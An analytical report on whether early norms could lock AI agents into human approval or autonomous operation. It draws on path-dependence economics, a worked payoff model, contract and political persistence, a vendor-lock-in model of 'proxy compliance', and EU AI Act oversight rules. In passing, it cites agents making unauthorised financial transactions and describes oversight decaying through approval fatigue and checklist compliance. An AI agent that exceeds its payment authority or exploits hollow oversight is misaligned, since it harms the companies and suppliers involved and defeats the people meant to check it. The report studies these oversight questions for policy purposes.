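# Could early AI deployment norms lock in human supervision or autonomous operation?

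## Human supervision, autonomous operation and the meaning of lock-in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions through software tools. For example, an agent that pays supplier invoices reads each invoice, matches it against the purchase order and the delivery record, checks the supplier's bank details and sends the money. Human supervision of this agent can take two forms. An employee can approve each payment before the money moves, which is called having a human in the loop, or the agent can pay by itself while an employee watches and can stop the payments, which is called having a human on the loop. In autonomous operation, nobody approves or watches individual payments, though managers set spending limits beforehand and auditors check a sample at the end of the quarter.

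Companies, software makers, insurers and legislators are now choosing among these arrangements for many kinds of agents. Agents change quickly, so an arrangement that suits an agent of 2026 may not suit one of 2030. If today's choice becomes too expensive to undo, it will stay in place even if it no longer suits the agents in use.

These terms have no settled meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count as "in the loop" anyone who takes an active part in a system's operation, including people who label data. Here the phrase covers only a person whose approval the agent needs before it acts. "Autonomous" is even less clear. On the scale in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent at level 5 operates "fully autonomously" while a human monitors it and can intervene, which is a human on the loop in the sense above. *Defining AI Agents*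 (2026) more usefully distinguishes autonomy (how far an agent acts without its user's involvement) from capability (how well it performs on benchmarks). Whatever the model's capability, people choose how much autonomy to give it, so they can require a very capable agent to wait for a clerk's approval or let a mediocre one run alone.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) argues that designs with a human in or on the loop either scale poorly or intervene too late for agents' workloads. For example, a person who must approve every invoice cannot read five thousand a day. Having someone monitor payments instead is a possible compromise, but they may not notice a bad one until after the bank has sent it.

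### Path dependence, switching costs and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and benefits. Puffert's *path dependence* describes a standard example, railway gauge. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for his railways. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. It has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock because replacements had to fit the equipment already in use, and each new line benefited from matching its neighbours.

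Puffert takes three conditions for this kind of persistence from the early work of the economic historian Paul David: parts that must fit each other, gains from doing what others do, and investments that their owners cannot easily recover. All three could apply to an accounts department. The approval screen has to fit the accounting software and the bank's rules on who may authorise a transfer. A company gains by using the payment protocol that its suppliers use. And it cannot recover the money it spent on training approvers if it stops using them.

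A switching cost is what a person, firm or state must spend or lose to move from one arrangement to the other. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments that a buyer makes in its current seller and would have to make again for a new one. The same reasoning applies to a company that stops having people approve payments, even though it may well keep the same seller. It has already written controls and trained staff for approval, and it must now pay for spending limits, monitoring and audits. A company that brings approval back must hire and train people for a job it had abolished.

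Lock-in is the persistence of an arrangement after a better one is available, because earlier adoption made change too costly. Farrell and Klemperer write in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that it hinders customers from responding to "(predictable or unpredictable)" changes in efficiency. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, uses the term more broadly, for a system's entry into a "trapping region" that it cannot leave without an outside shock, even if it settles in the best possible state. The narrower sense fits the question about AI agents, which concerns arrangements that are no longer the best.

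When adopters choose one after another and gain from matching each other, the preferences of early adopters count for more in the long run than those of later ones. Klemperer calls this "excess early power", and economists derive it from formal models. Firms that set up agents in 2026 choose with that year's agents in mind.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Most path dependence does no harm. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides it into three degrees to separate the harmless cases from the wasteful ones, and illustrates them with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats.

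Suppose that the two formats were equally good and that VHS won by chance. The choice lasted and nobody lost by it. This is first-degree path dependence. Suppose instead that Beta turned out to be better, but that nobody could have known it when buyers made their choice. The outcome is regrettable, and still nobody made an error; this is the second degree. In the third degree people knew enough to choose Beta and VHS won all the same, perhaps because each buyer preferred Beta without knowing that the others did too. The third degree also covers a present in which everyone understands that a switch to Beta would bring more than it costs, and no one switches. (These were hypothetical versions. In the actual history, by Liebowitz and Margolis's account, VHS won because its tapes ran longer.)

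Suppose a company builds its invoice payment system around human approval in 2026. By 2030, switching to autonomous operation with audits would cost $400,000 and save $100,000 a year, after accounting for fraud and errors. The company already plans to replace the whole system in three years, so it is right to keep human approval because switching would save only $300,000 before then.

- If the company foresaw all this in 2026 and approval was still the best choice over the system's life, the case is first-degree.
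- If nobody in 2026 could have known how reliable agents would become, it is second-degree.
- If the company had good reason to expect the change, and for an extra $50,000 could have bought a system that let it turn approval off later, but did not, it is third-degree.
- If the system will run for another ten years, so that conversion would save a million dollars for the same $400,000, and the company knows this and still does not convert, that is third-degree as well.

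Only the third degree is a failure, because only in that case could people have chosen better with what they knew at the time.

Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare because they require that somebody knows which choice is better and that nobody finds a way to profit from knowing it. A software seller who was sure that autonomous payment would win could cover the early customers' conversion costs and earn the money back later. David replies that this way of counting takes the cost of switching as given. The $400,000 cost makes it rational to stay in 2030, but it results from what the company built in 2026, and an adviser at that time should have asked how much of it was avoidable. He also criticizes Liebowitz and Margolis for dropping the distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public action. That distinction matters for agents because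 a legislature can amend a rule that no single company can escape.

Puffert observes that the cases in this literature typically involve imperfect foresight, which would put most of them in the second degree. Imperfect foresight only partly excuses those who are setting up agents now. Klemperer notes that in the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later develop a better keyboard than QWERTY, even though nobody could yet have named it. He also doubts that anything could have persuaded the early typists to wait. A company in 2026 cannot know whether approval or autonomous operation will suit the agents of 2030, but it knows that agents are changing, which is reason enough to work out what it would cost to keep an inexpensive way of reversing its choice.

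### A test for lock-in

In this report, an arrangement is locked in if it persists because of costs that earlier adoption created, even though a better one is available. "Better" means better for someone starting afresh, ignoring the cost of conversion. If that cost counted, any expensive conversion would make the old arrangement the best one by definition. The invoice company with three years left on its system is therefore locked in, even if it made no mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis would recognise. The definition leaves open whether anyone could have avoided the lock-in.

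Many long-lived arrangements are not locked in. A company that keeps its approvers because fraud without them would cost more than their wages is not locked in, however old the practice. The same is true of a country whose legislators require a human signature because voters today want a person to answer for the decision. Any claim that an alternative is better must also specify for whom, because faster payment with more errors may suit the company and hurt its suppliers.

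David (1999) argues in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that a case for path dependence has to establish first that more than one stable course was open at the moment of choice, and second that the selection came about either without a collective decision on the result or through a dominant actor who gave little weight to the consequences that matter now. A product manager who turns approval prompts on for one release to reduce complaints would be such an actor. David also rejects the presumption that whatever survives is close to the best until someone proves otherwise. There is no reason to presume this of either supervision or autonomy in AI agents, so a claim that either has become entrenched needs the same proof.

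The test can give different results for a task, a firm, an industry and a legal system. Switching a single task, such as paying invoices, between human supervision and autonomous operation may take only one software setting, in which case nothing is locked in. But the firm may have a bank mandate, an audit plan and a dozen job descriptions that all assume a named approver. Across an industry, banks, insurers and suppliers may have adapted to one another so closely that no firm can switch alone, just as a railway gains nothing by changing its gauge while its neighbours keep theirs. In a legal system, the change may require an act of parliament even if each firm could make it in a week.

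Choices that make sense at a lower level can also produce the trap at a higher one. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who either delegate to an AI system or check its output. It finds that delegation that suits each user can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. In this model, the harm is to shared standards of knowledge. The argument is theoretical and describes AI users in general more than companies with agents. Still, it gives a reason not to infer the state of an industry from the state of its firms.

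Lock-in can be partial or temporary. David points out that people patch bad arrangements long before they abandon them, and that outside events can break an established arrangement, as microwave transmission undermined the regulation of American telephony from the 1950s on. A company stuck with human approval of payments, for example, can raise the amount below which nobody reviews them. This patch makes the old arrangement easier to live with, which weakens the case for replacing it.

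### Five possible causes

Oversight laws mostly push towards supervision. A rule such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, could stay in force after agents start to outperform their reviewers.

Liability rules could encourage either human supervision or autonomous operation. A company will keep its human approvers if their signatures help show that it took care, but it has a reason to do without them if signing mainly creates one more person to sue.

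Insurance terms could also favour supervision or autonomous operation. A policy that covers an agent's losses only when a person approved the action favours supervision. If the policy pays regardless, companies have one less reason to employ approvers.

Defaults in agent software and protocols matter because many users may never change them. Approval prompts that are on from the start favour supervision, while a payment protocol without a human confirmation step favours autonomy.

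The cost of rebuilding workflows also makes it harder to replace whichever arrangement came first. This cost may be higher for a return to supervision than for a move to autonomous operation if the people who used to check the work have left or lost the skill.

People who trust agents more than clerks and people who trust them less both have reason to care whether a company can switch between supervision and autonomous operation, because either can outlive its use. A clerk who faces hundreds of prompts a day may stop reading them, a condition that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". The company then still pays the clerk and pays its suppliers late, while fraudulent invoices go through with a signature suggesting that somebody checked them. Under autonomous operation, criminals might find a way to forge bank details that the agent does not detect. The company would want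 human reviewers again, but if nobody on its staff knew the suppliers any more, it would keep losing money while it recruited. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorised financial transactions among the things that agents may do, and they review studies in which people lose skills through long use of automation.

### How far companies have deployed agents in late 2026

Executives report widespread use of agents, but not of unsupervised agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In a survey by the services firm Genpact, 79% had agents in production, but only 20% said they used them broadly and consistently across functions (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI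 Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). About 15% of the 501 executives Deloitte surveyed reported coordinated use of several agents at scale, according to Inc. Russia.

Few of these surveys cover supervision. One that does, by Tata Consultancy Services, questioned more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. It found that 10% of organisations let agents take decisions in several business functions without human sign-off, according to Sostav's Russian-language report *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives, 48% said that agents act across workflows and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). The firms behind all five surveys sell AI services or advice. The questions differed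 between surveys, so the 79% and the 40% do not contradict each other.

In the Tata survey, 90% of executives also said that the ability to work with different AI models and providers mattered to their investment decisions. Sostav reports that 7% of companies have a company-wide plan for keeping operations running through a change of provider. Moving from human approval to autonomous operation, or back, can be a bigger change than switching providers, because it also alters jobs and internal controls.

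## Economic models of how an early arrangement persists

A company may keep human approval, or autonomous operation, only because the firms it deals with do the same. A small illustrative model with invented numbers shows how much of this dependence it takes to keep a whole industry from switching.

### A worked example

Every firm in an industry pays its invoices through AI agents. Some firms are supervised, meaning that a person approves each payment, and the others are autonomous. Let x be the share of a firm's trading partners that are supervised. In a year a firm earns:

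- 10 + 5x if it is supervised
- 12 + 5(1 − x) if it is autonomous

By itself, human supervision is worth 10 to a firm and autonomous operation is worth 12, so autonomous operation is better by 2. The terms with a 5 are what a firm gains by matching its partners, for instance because both sides keep the same kind of payment record and settle disputes faster.

If everyone is supervised, x is 1 and each firm earns 15. A firm that switched alone would earn 12, because it would no longer match any of its partners. If all of them switched, each would earn 17. A supervised firm does better by staying as long as 10 + 5x is greater than 12 + 5(1 − x), or when x is above 0.7. So a firm doesn't gain by switching until 30% of its partners have left supervision, and after that each departure makes the next one more attractive.

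Switching also costs money. Suppose new controls and audits cost 1 a year, and let x be the share of a supervised firm's partners that are also supervised. The firm earns 10 + 5x if it stays supervised and 11 + 5(1 − x) if it switches to autonomous operation, so it stays while x is above 0.6. This means 40% of its partners now have to switch before it does.

Autonomous operation can persist in the same way. Suppose every firm is already autonomous, but fraud against agents gets worse, so that supervision is worth 12 by itself and autonomy 10. Each firm earns 15 and would earn 17 if all returned to supervision. If returning costs 1 a year, a firm stays autonomous as long as more than 60% of its partners do. If firms have lost skills, returning may cost 3 a year, and a firm then stays autonomous as long as more than 40% of its partners do.

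| Present arrangement | Yearly cost of switching | Share of partners that keeps a firm in place | Each firm earns if all stay | Each firm earns if all switch, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0 | 70% | 15 | 17 |
| Supervised | 1 | 60% | 15 | 16 |
| Autonomous | 1 | 60% | 15 | 16 |
| Autonomous | 3 | 40% | 15 | 14 |

If switching back to supervision costs each firm 0 or 1 a year, the only obstacle is that no firm wants to go first, and a trade association could solve this by setting a common date. In this example, a common date stops working once the cost passes 2 a year. At a cost of 3, each firm that switched would end up with 14 instead of 15 for as long as it bore the cost. Supervision would still be better for an industry starting afresh, so this is lock-in in the sense defined earlier.

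The model takes the first value of x as given. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses a standard mathematical example to show how chance could set that value. An urn holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The proportion of red settles in every trial, but at a different level each time, and the first few draws have most of the influence. If accidents such as a vendor's launch date or one bank's policy partly determine what early adopters of agents choose, and later adopters copy them, two similar industries could settle on different arrangements.

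### Why standard contract terms persist

Contracts are a plausible source of the gain from matching. A company's agreements with its bank and suppliers specify who may authorise a payment. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, ask why companies keep using standard terms in bond agreements and corporate charters even where those terms work badly.

Part of their answer is that a contract term becomes more valuable as more firms use it. They call the benefits of past use "learning benefits". If many firms have already used a clause, courts have ruled on what it means and lawyers can copy it with little risk of a drafting error. "Network benefits" come from future use. As long as other firms have the same clause, courts will go on interpreting it and lawyers who know it will be easy to find. Only later users get learning benefits from earlier ones, so the first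 company to write a clause that lets an agent pay without approval would bear the drafting cost and the legal uncertainty, while competitors that copied it later would get a tested clause for free.

Kahan and Klausner describe three bad results. A term that was once the best can become obsolete but remain standard, a poor term can become standard from the start, or a term can spread to firms that need a different one. An approval clause written for the agents of 2026 could be obsolete by 2030 and still be standard. A clause on autonomous payment could spread to small suppliers that need a different one, if they signed it because the large suppliers had. Insurers' standard forms might persist for similar reasons.

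The lawyer who drafts the contract also has his own reason to use standard clauses. Clients judge him mostly by results, and they forgive a failed clause more readily if every other firm used it too. Kahan and Klausner draw on a model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which advisers copy one another even when they privately expect another choice to do better, because the blame for a shared mistake is smaller. A lawyer whose client loses money through a standard approval clause can point out that the rest of the industry used it, which he couldn't do if he had written a new clause for autonomous payment.

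People may also prefer whatever they already have. Kahan and Klausner cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers. One group had reliable, fairly expensive service, and the other had less reliable service at rates 30% lower. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and only about 6% chose the other group's. The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity. Kahan and Klausner concede that such studies cannot be conclusive, and they only conjecture that parties to a new contract treat the standard term as something they already have.

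The models don't estimate how large any of these effects is. For agents, I expect learning benefits to be small at first, because courts take years to rule on a clause. The exception is where companies carry over clauses written for human clerks, which favour supervision. Later, the same benefits would protect whichever clause had become common.

More recently, Buccola and Hoffman argue in *Precedent Terms* that sophisticated parties often cannot estimate what a change in a term is worth, so they do not trade it against the price. Instead, they start from the terms of recent deals and argue over departures. If that holds for approval clauses, a supplier who would accept autonomous payment has no obvious discount to offer or ask for, and the old clause stays.

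### Why laws create groups that defend them

Laws can persist because they change who takes part in politics. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, observes that public policies often create "spoils", which give recipients a reason to organise. In his example, from the political scientist Theda Skocpol, American Civil War veterans organised to demand further pension increases after Congress had first made the pensions more generous.

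A law requiring a certified reviewer for every large automated payment would create jobs for reviewers, customers for the schools that train them and a market for approval software. Reviewers, schools and software vendors would all have something to lose if agents became reliable enough to do without review. Software companies whose products have no approval step would likewise defend a law that let agents pay on their own, as would firms that had closed their review departments and did not want to pay for new ones.

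Pierson points out that a law can also prompt its opponents to organise. The American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, and executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or retailers found that they had a common interest. They founded or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. An oversight mandate that covers banks, hospitals and employers together might unite its opponents in the same way, so it will not necessarily last once enacted.

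People also make commitments that depend on a policy. In the American pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Moving to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own, and Pierson thinks this made large-scale privatisation unthinkable under Reagan. Britain had no mature earnings-related scheme because Conservative and Labour governments had kept alternating, and Thatcher could shift provision towards private pensions. The comparison suggests that a rule becomes harder to change as it ages. A legislature that revisits an oversight law after two years will find fewer careers and software systems built around it than one that waits fifteen.

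Pierson expects such effects to be strongest where interest groups are not yet well established, which is the case for AI agents in 2026. He also acknowledges that the research consists mostly of persuasive examples and that nobody knows how common the effects are.

### Burnat and Davidson's model of provider, deployer and regulator

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a formal model of dependence on a vendor. It bears on what happens to the quality of supervision inside a company that cannot easily leave its supplier, which neither contracts nor laws explain. The model's switching cost is the cost of leaving one provider's AI system, and it does not represent a change from supervision to autonomous operation or back.

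The provider first decides how easy its system will be to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm, which Burnat and Davidson call mitigation. The deployer sees both choices, then adopts the system if auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a procurement standard, and decides how closely to monitor it. If harm then occurs and there is usable evidence, the regulator penalises the provider and the deployer can recover part of its loss.

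Burnat and Davidson solve the game backwards, beginning with the deployer. Monitoring costs money, so it is worthwhile only if the deployer can use the evidence. A deployer's complaints carry a much less credible threat if it cannot leave. The model represents this by dividing the share of the loss that the deployer can recover with evidence by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. The higher s is, the less the deployer monitors.

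The provider anticipates this. It makes its system exactly as auditable as the minimum requires, because anything more would cost money and expose it to more penalties. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. Less monitoring means less evidence and smaller expected penalties, so the provider spends less on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", in which the provider meets the visible standard but mitigates less than would be best for society.

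In their numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without mitigation and falls one for one with mitigation, e. The auditability minimum is 0.2, and most other parameters are 1. Monitoring, m, and mitigation then have to satisfy two equations:

- m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)
- e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

Here Δ is the strength of independent audits, which work without either company's help. Burnat and Davidson solve the equations for three settings.

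| Setting | Switching cost s | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and lowers expected harm by about 27%. Adding strong audits eliminates the harm, but they would do so even if the switching cost were still 9, because with these parameters an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson call lock-in an amplifier and say that the problem can arise without much of it.

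Monitoring is lowest in the setting with no harm, because there is nothing to find. A researcher therefore cannot tell from low monitoring alone whether a company is trapped or has a safe system.

Monitoring in the model is also broader than human supervision, and a deployer could do much of it with software. But the argument also applies to a company that keeps a person on the loop. If the company is locked in to the provider of its invoice agent, it will get less of a remedy when that person reports that the agent keeps paying duplicate invoices, so it has less reason to pay for the job. It might cut the person's hours but keep the job title to satisfy an auditor. Dependence on a vendor could therefore weaken supervision that a law or a contract formally preserves.

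Burnat and Davidson note that their model has one provider and a single round of play, so reputations cannot form and rivals cannot undercut the provider. They also set the switching cost outside the model. They did not calibrate the example to data, so 0.37 and 0.27 illustrate the direction of the effect and are not estimates for any real industry.

### AI as adviser and AI as autonomous agent

In the models so far, a firm's choice affects its partners only through the gain from matching. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that autonomous agents would also change how firms treat each other. His essay *Two Models for Agentic AI* (Project Syndicate, 28 March 2025; reprinted in the Gulf Times) contrasts two directions for the industry. It could build AI advisers, which give a person recommendations suited to the case and leave the decision to that person, or autonomous agents, which decide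 on the person's behalf.

He prefers advisers partly because people learn by making decisions and because he expects a focus on autonomous agents to eliminate more jobs. His most original argument concerns bargaining. When a company buys a component, both sides gain from the sale but want different prices. A buyer known never to compromise could force a seller with no other customers to accept very little. Few people behave like this, because they care about their reputation and lack the nerve, but someone could train an agent to do it every time. An adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person could still reject it.

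Acemoglu expects more inequality if only some firms have such agents. If all firms have them, he expects negotiations to resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Sometimes neither side would give way, and they would miss a sale that would have benefited both.

In the worked example, this would lower the 17 that firms earn when everyone is autonomous. A firm could adopt a hard-bargaining agent to protect itself from its partners' agents, and all the firms could end up earning less than the 15 they earned under supervision. This bad outcome arises in a different way, because each firm adopts the agent to gain at the others' expense.

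The essay offers no data, and its argument depends on how people train the agents. A purchasing manager can also order a human negotiator to hold out, and a company that will need the same supplier next year has reason to give its agent some room to compromise. I find the point about commitment most convincing, which is that a person with the final say can always give in and the other side knows it.

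According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu has since named four reasons why developers might neglect assistive tools, including the business models of the large technology companies and mutual uncertainty about demand. Developers doubt that companies would buy tools that help workers, and companies cannot plan around tools that nobody sells. This is the same first-mover problem as in the worked example, but it arises one stage earlier, among the people who build agents, and it favours autonomy.

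A model he built with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar raises a problem for his preference for advisers. As Kommersant's *Ловушка искусственного интеллекта* ("The artificial intelligence trap") describes it, people make good decisions by combining general knowledge that a community accumulates with knowledge of their own situation. Accurate recommendations from agentic AI improve today's decisions but reduce the effort people put into learning. Beyond some level of accuracy, the shared stock of knowledge can collapse. That loss is one reason the cost of returning to supervision might rise from 1 to 3. But in that account the harm comes from good recommendations, which an adviser also supplies. An employee who approves whatever the adviser proposes could lose the ability to judge it, even though the employee's approval is still formally required.

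### Can firms foresee the trap and avoid it?

Liebowitz and Margolis object that somebody will find a way to profit from ending a lock-in. A vendor, for example, could pay the first firms to switch. The worked example can test this objection.

The numbers partly support them. Suppose autonomy is better, and 100 supervised firms each face a switching cost of 1 a year. The first firm to move would earn 11 a year instead of 15, so a vendor must offer it 4. The required payment shrinks with each firm that moves and reaches zero after 40 have moved. If the vendor pays each of those 40 firms for one year, at the rate that applied when it moved, it spends about 80. Once all 100 firms have moved, their combined earnings are 100 a year higher than before, net of the switching cost. A vendor that collected half of that gain would recover the 80 in less than two years.

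A vendor that pays the subsidy must be able to recover it from later customers, though. If the agents use an open payment protocol, the remaining 60 firms can buy from a rival that paid no subsidy. Pierson makes this objection in a 2000 article, arguing that many benefits of growing adoption go to people other than the investor, and that patents and venture capital do not help an investor who cannot charge for those benefits. A vendor could avoid this with a proprietary system. Its customers would then depend on it, and Burnat and Davidson cite older research on how sellers in such markets "invest then harvest", charging new customers low prices and customers who can no longer leave high ones. The subsidy would then replace one lock-in with another, in which deployers have less reason to monitor.

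Subsidies also fail when returning to supervision is expensive. If autonomous firms must pay 3 a year to restore supervision, the first firm to return loses 6, and the vendor has to compensate 60 firms at a total cost of about 180. After the switch, the industry earns less than before for as long as the yearly cost lasts, so nobody would finance it. A vendor could, however, profitably train reviewers in advance if it expected demand for them.

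Expectations can move firms away from supervision without any subsidy. If every supervised firm expects the others to leave next year, leaving is the best choice for each, so they all leave. The worked example therefore has two stable outcomes when switching costs are low, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one firms reach. A large bank could determine the outcome for thousands of customers by announcing the end of manual approval.

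A vendor cannot use subsidies to get around a law. Pierson argues that the forces that correct inefficiency in markets are weaker in politics, because inefficient institutions seldom face competitors, elected officials have short time horizons, and most legislative procedures make it easier to keep a rule than to change it. He accepts that policymakers can do little about path dependence that nobody could have recognised in advance.

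A more serious difficulty is that the worked example makes each firm choose one arrangement for all its payments, although real agents allow a mix. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes current products in which people limit what an agent may do, the agent alerts them when it needs approval, and a running log records each step. A company could let such an agent pay small invoices from known suppliers by itself and require approval for the rest.

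In the case where autonomy is better and switching is free, a mixed firm can match every partner by getting approval before it pays supervised partners and paying autonomous partners without it. If running both systems costs an extra 1 a year, the mixed firm earns 16 − 2x. That is more than a supervised firm earns once x falls below about 0.86, so only 14% of its partners have to move first, instead of 30%. If running both systems cost more than 2.1 a year, mixing would not speed up the change.

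A mixed firm also keeps some people who can check an invoice, which should hold down the cost of going back. But somebody has to build agents that hand work over well. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan argue that collaboration between people and agents raises its own technical problems, which computer scientists neglect in favour of full automation. They also write that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after being disappointed by automation. If so, early commitment to autonomy has not yet locked those businesses in.

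### Quantities that nobody has measured

The conclusions above depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured for AI agents. The most important is the gain from matching. A gain of 5 is enough to keep an industry in its current arrangement, but a gain of 1 would not be, because a supervised firm would then earn at most 11 and could earn 12 by switching alone. It is also unknown how many of a typical firm's partners are supervised, since surveys ask executives about their own companies.

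The costs of moving from supervision to autonomy and back are equally uncertain. The increase from 1 to 3 in the example and its duration are both assumptions. If a company could retrain its reviewers within a year, the increase would be short-lived and a collective return would soon pay for itself. There is also no figure for the cost of running both arrangements side by side, though a company that already does so could probably calculate it from its payroll and software bills.

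Burnat and Davidson propose indirect measures of dependence on vendors: how many of a deployer's tools work with only one provider, whether its prompts can move to another system, what retraining would cost and how often deployers switch. They warn against simply comparing industries, because those with strict audits may also have the greatest risks. A similar study of supervision could follow companies that turned off human approval and record how many later restored it, how long that took and what they paid.

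## Laws that require human oversight, and how they have been amended

A company that must by law keep a human reviewer cannot switch to autonomous operation, however cheap the switch would be. How much this limits the company depends on what the reviewer must do and how easily legislators can change the rule. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the broadest such law, but for most systems it requires much less than human approval of every action.

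### Which agents the AI Act covers

Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, applies only to high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates. Or its provider may intend it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring or education. Many agents meet neither condition, so Article 14 does not apply to them.

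*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to common kinds of agents. An agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk. One that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses someone's creditworthiness, and a customer service agent only if its work feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. Article 14 therefore does not require the accounts department in the earlier examples to keep approving every payment.

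### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose a company uses an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails rejections. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, obliges the provider to design such an agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
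- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse what it has produced
- intervene, or stop the agent in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 does not require anyone to approve an action before the agent takes it, and reversing an output presupposes that the agent has already produced one. The article would allow a recruiter to let the agent send its rejections while she watches and withdraws the mistaken ones, which makes her a human on the loop rather than in the loop. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both agents that ask for confirmation at every step and fully autonomous ones.

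Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider that gives its agent more freedom may therefore have to add controls. But if agents become more reliable, the risk falls, and the required oversight can fall too without an amendment. This makes Article 14 less likely than a rule that prescribes a fixed procedure to require oversight that is no longer needed. However reliable the system becomes, though, some person must still be able to oversee it.

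The EU AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule would still apply if software became better at recognising faces than any two people working together. The two-person check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

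The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version of May 2026, requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Companies may organise this work as they like, but they must follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider's product decision can become a legal requirement. For example, if the instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, the company must arrange for that, even though Article 14 doesn't demand it.

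Article 26 also requires a company to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that had dismissed all its recruiters would then have to stop hiring or quickly find new recruiters. The article doesn't require companies to keep trained staff in reserve, but it gives them a reason to, and doing so would make a return to supervision cheaper.

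Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. Flexible wording also leaves companies unsure how much oversight is enough. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. A cautious company might respond by having people approve everything.

### What the technical standards could fix

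Much of the missing detail will come from harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as technical specifications that European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request, to turn legal requirements into something an engineer can follow. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law, while one that departs from it must show that its own solution is good enough. Most providers will probably follow the standard, for much the same reasons that Kahan and Klausner gave for why standard contract terms persist.

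In January 2026, a single working draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to Nannini and colleagues. By August, human oversight had a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, whose table of contents appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute. The draft is 29 pages long, compared with about one page for Article 14. The draft's headings divide oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and one clause covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

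Judging by these headings, the draft does not make prior approval the normal form of oversight. Only the heading on biometric identification clearly concerns review beforehand, although an alert could also hold an action until somebody answers. If retrospective review alone were enough for some systems, a company could let an agent operate autonomously, check a sample afterwards, and still comply with a law that requires human oversight.

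The standard could still lock in more than the Act does. It has separate clauses on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, on tests for automation bias, and on training material for overseers. Once providers have built these into their products and assessors have learned to check for them, removing any of them will be expensive, whether or not they still help.

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that the recruitment agent has an override button and that a trained recruiter sits in front of it. The company would pass even if she had approved everything unread for ten years. An empirical study could show that her work had stopped making a difference, and a legislature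 would need that kind of evidence before changing the rule.

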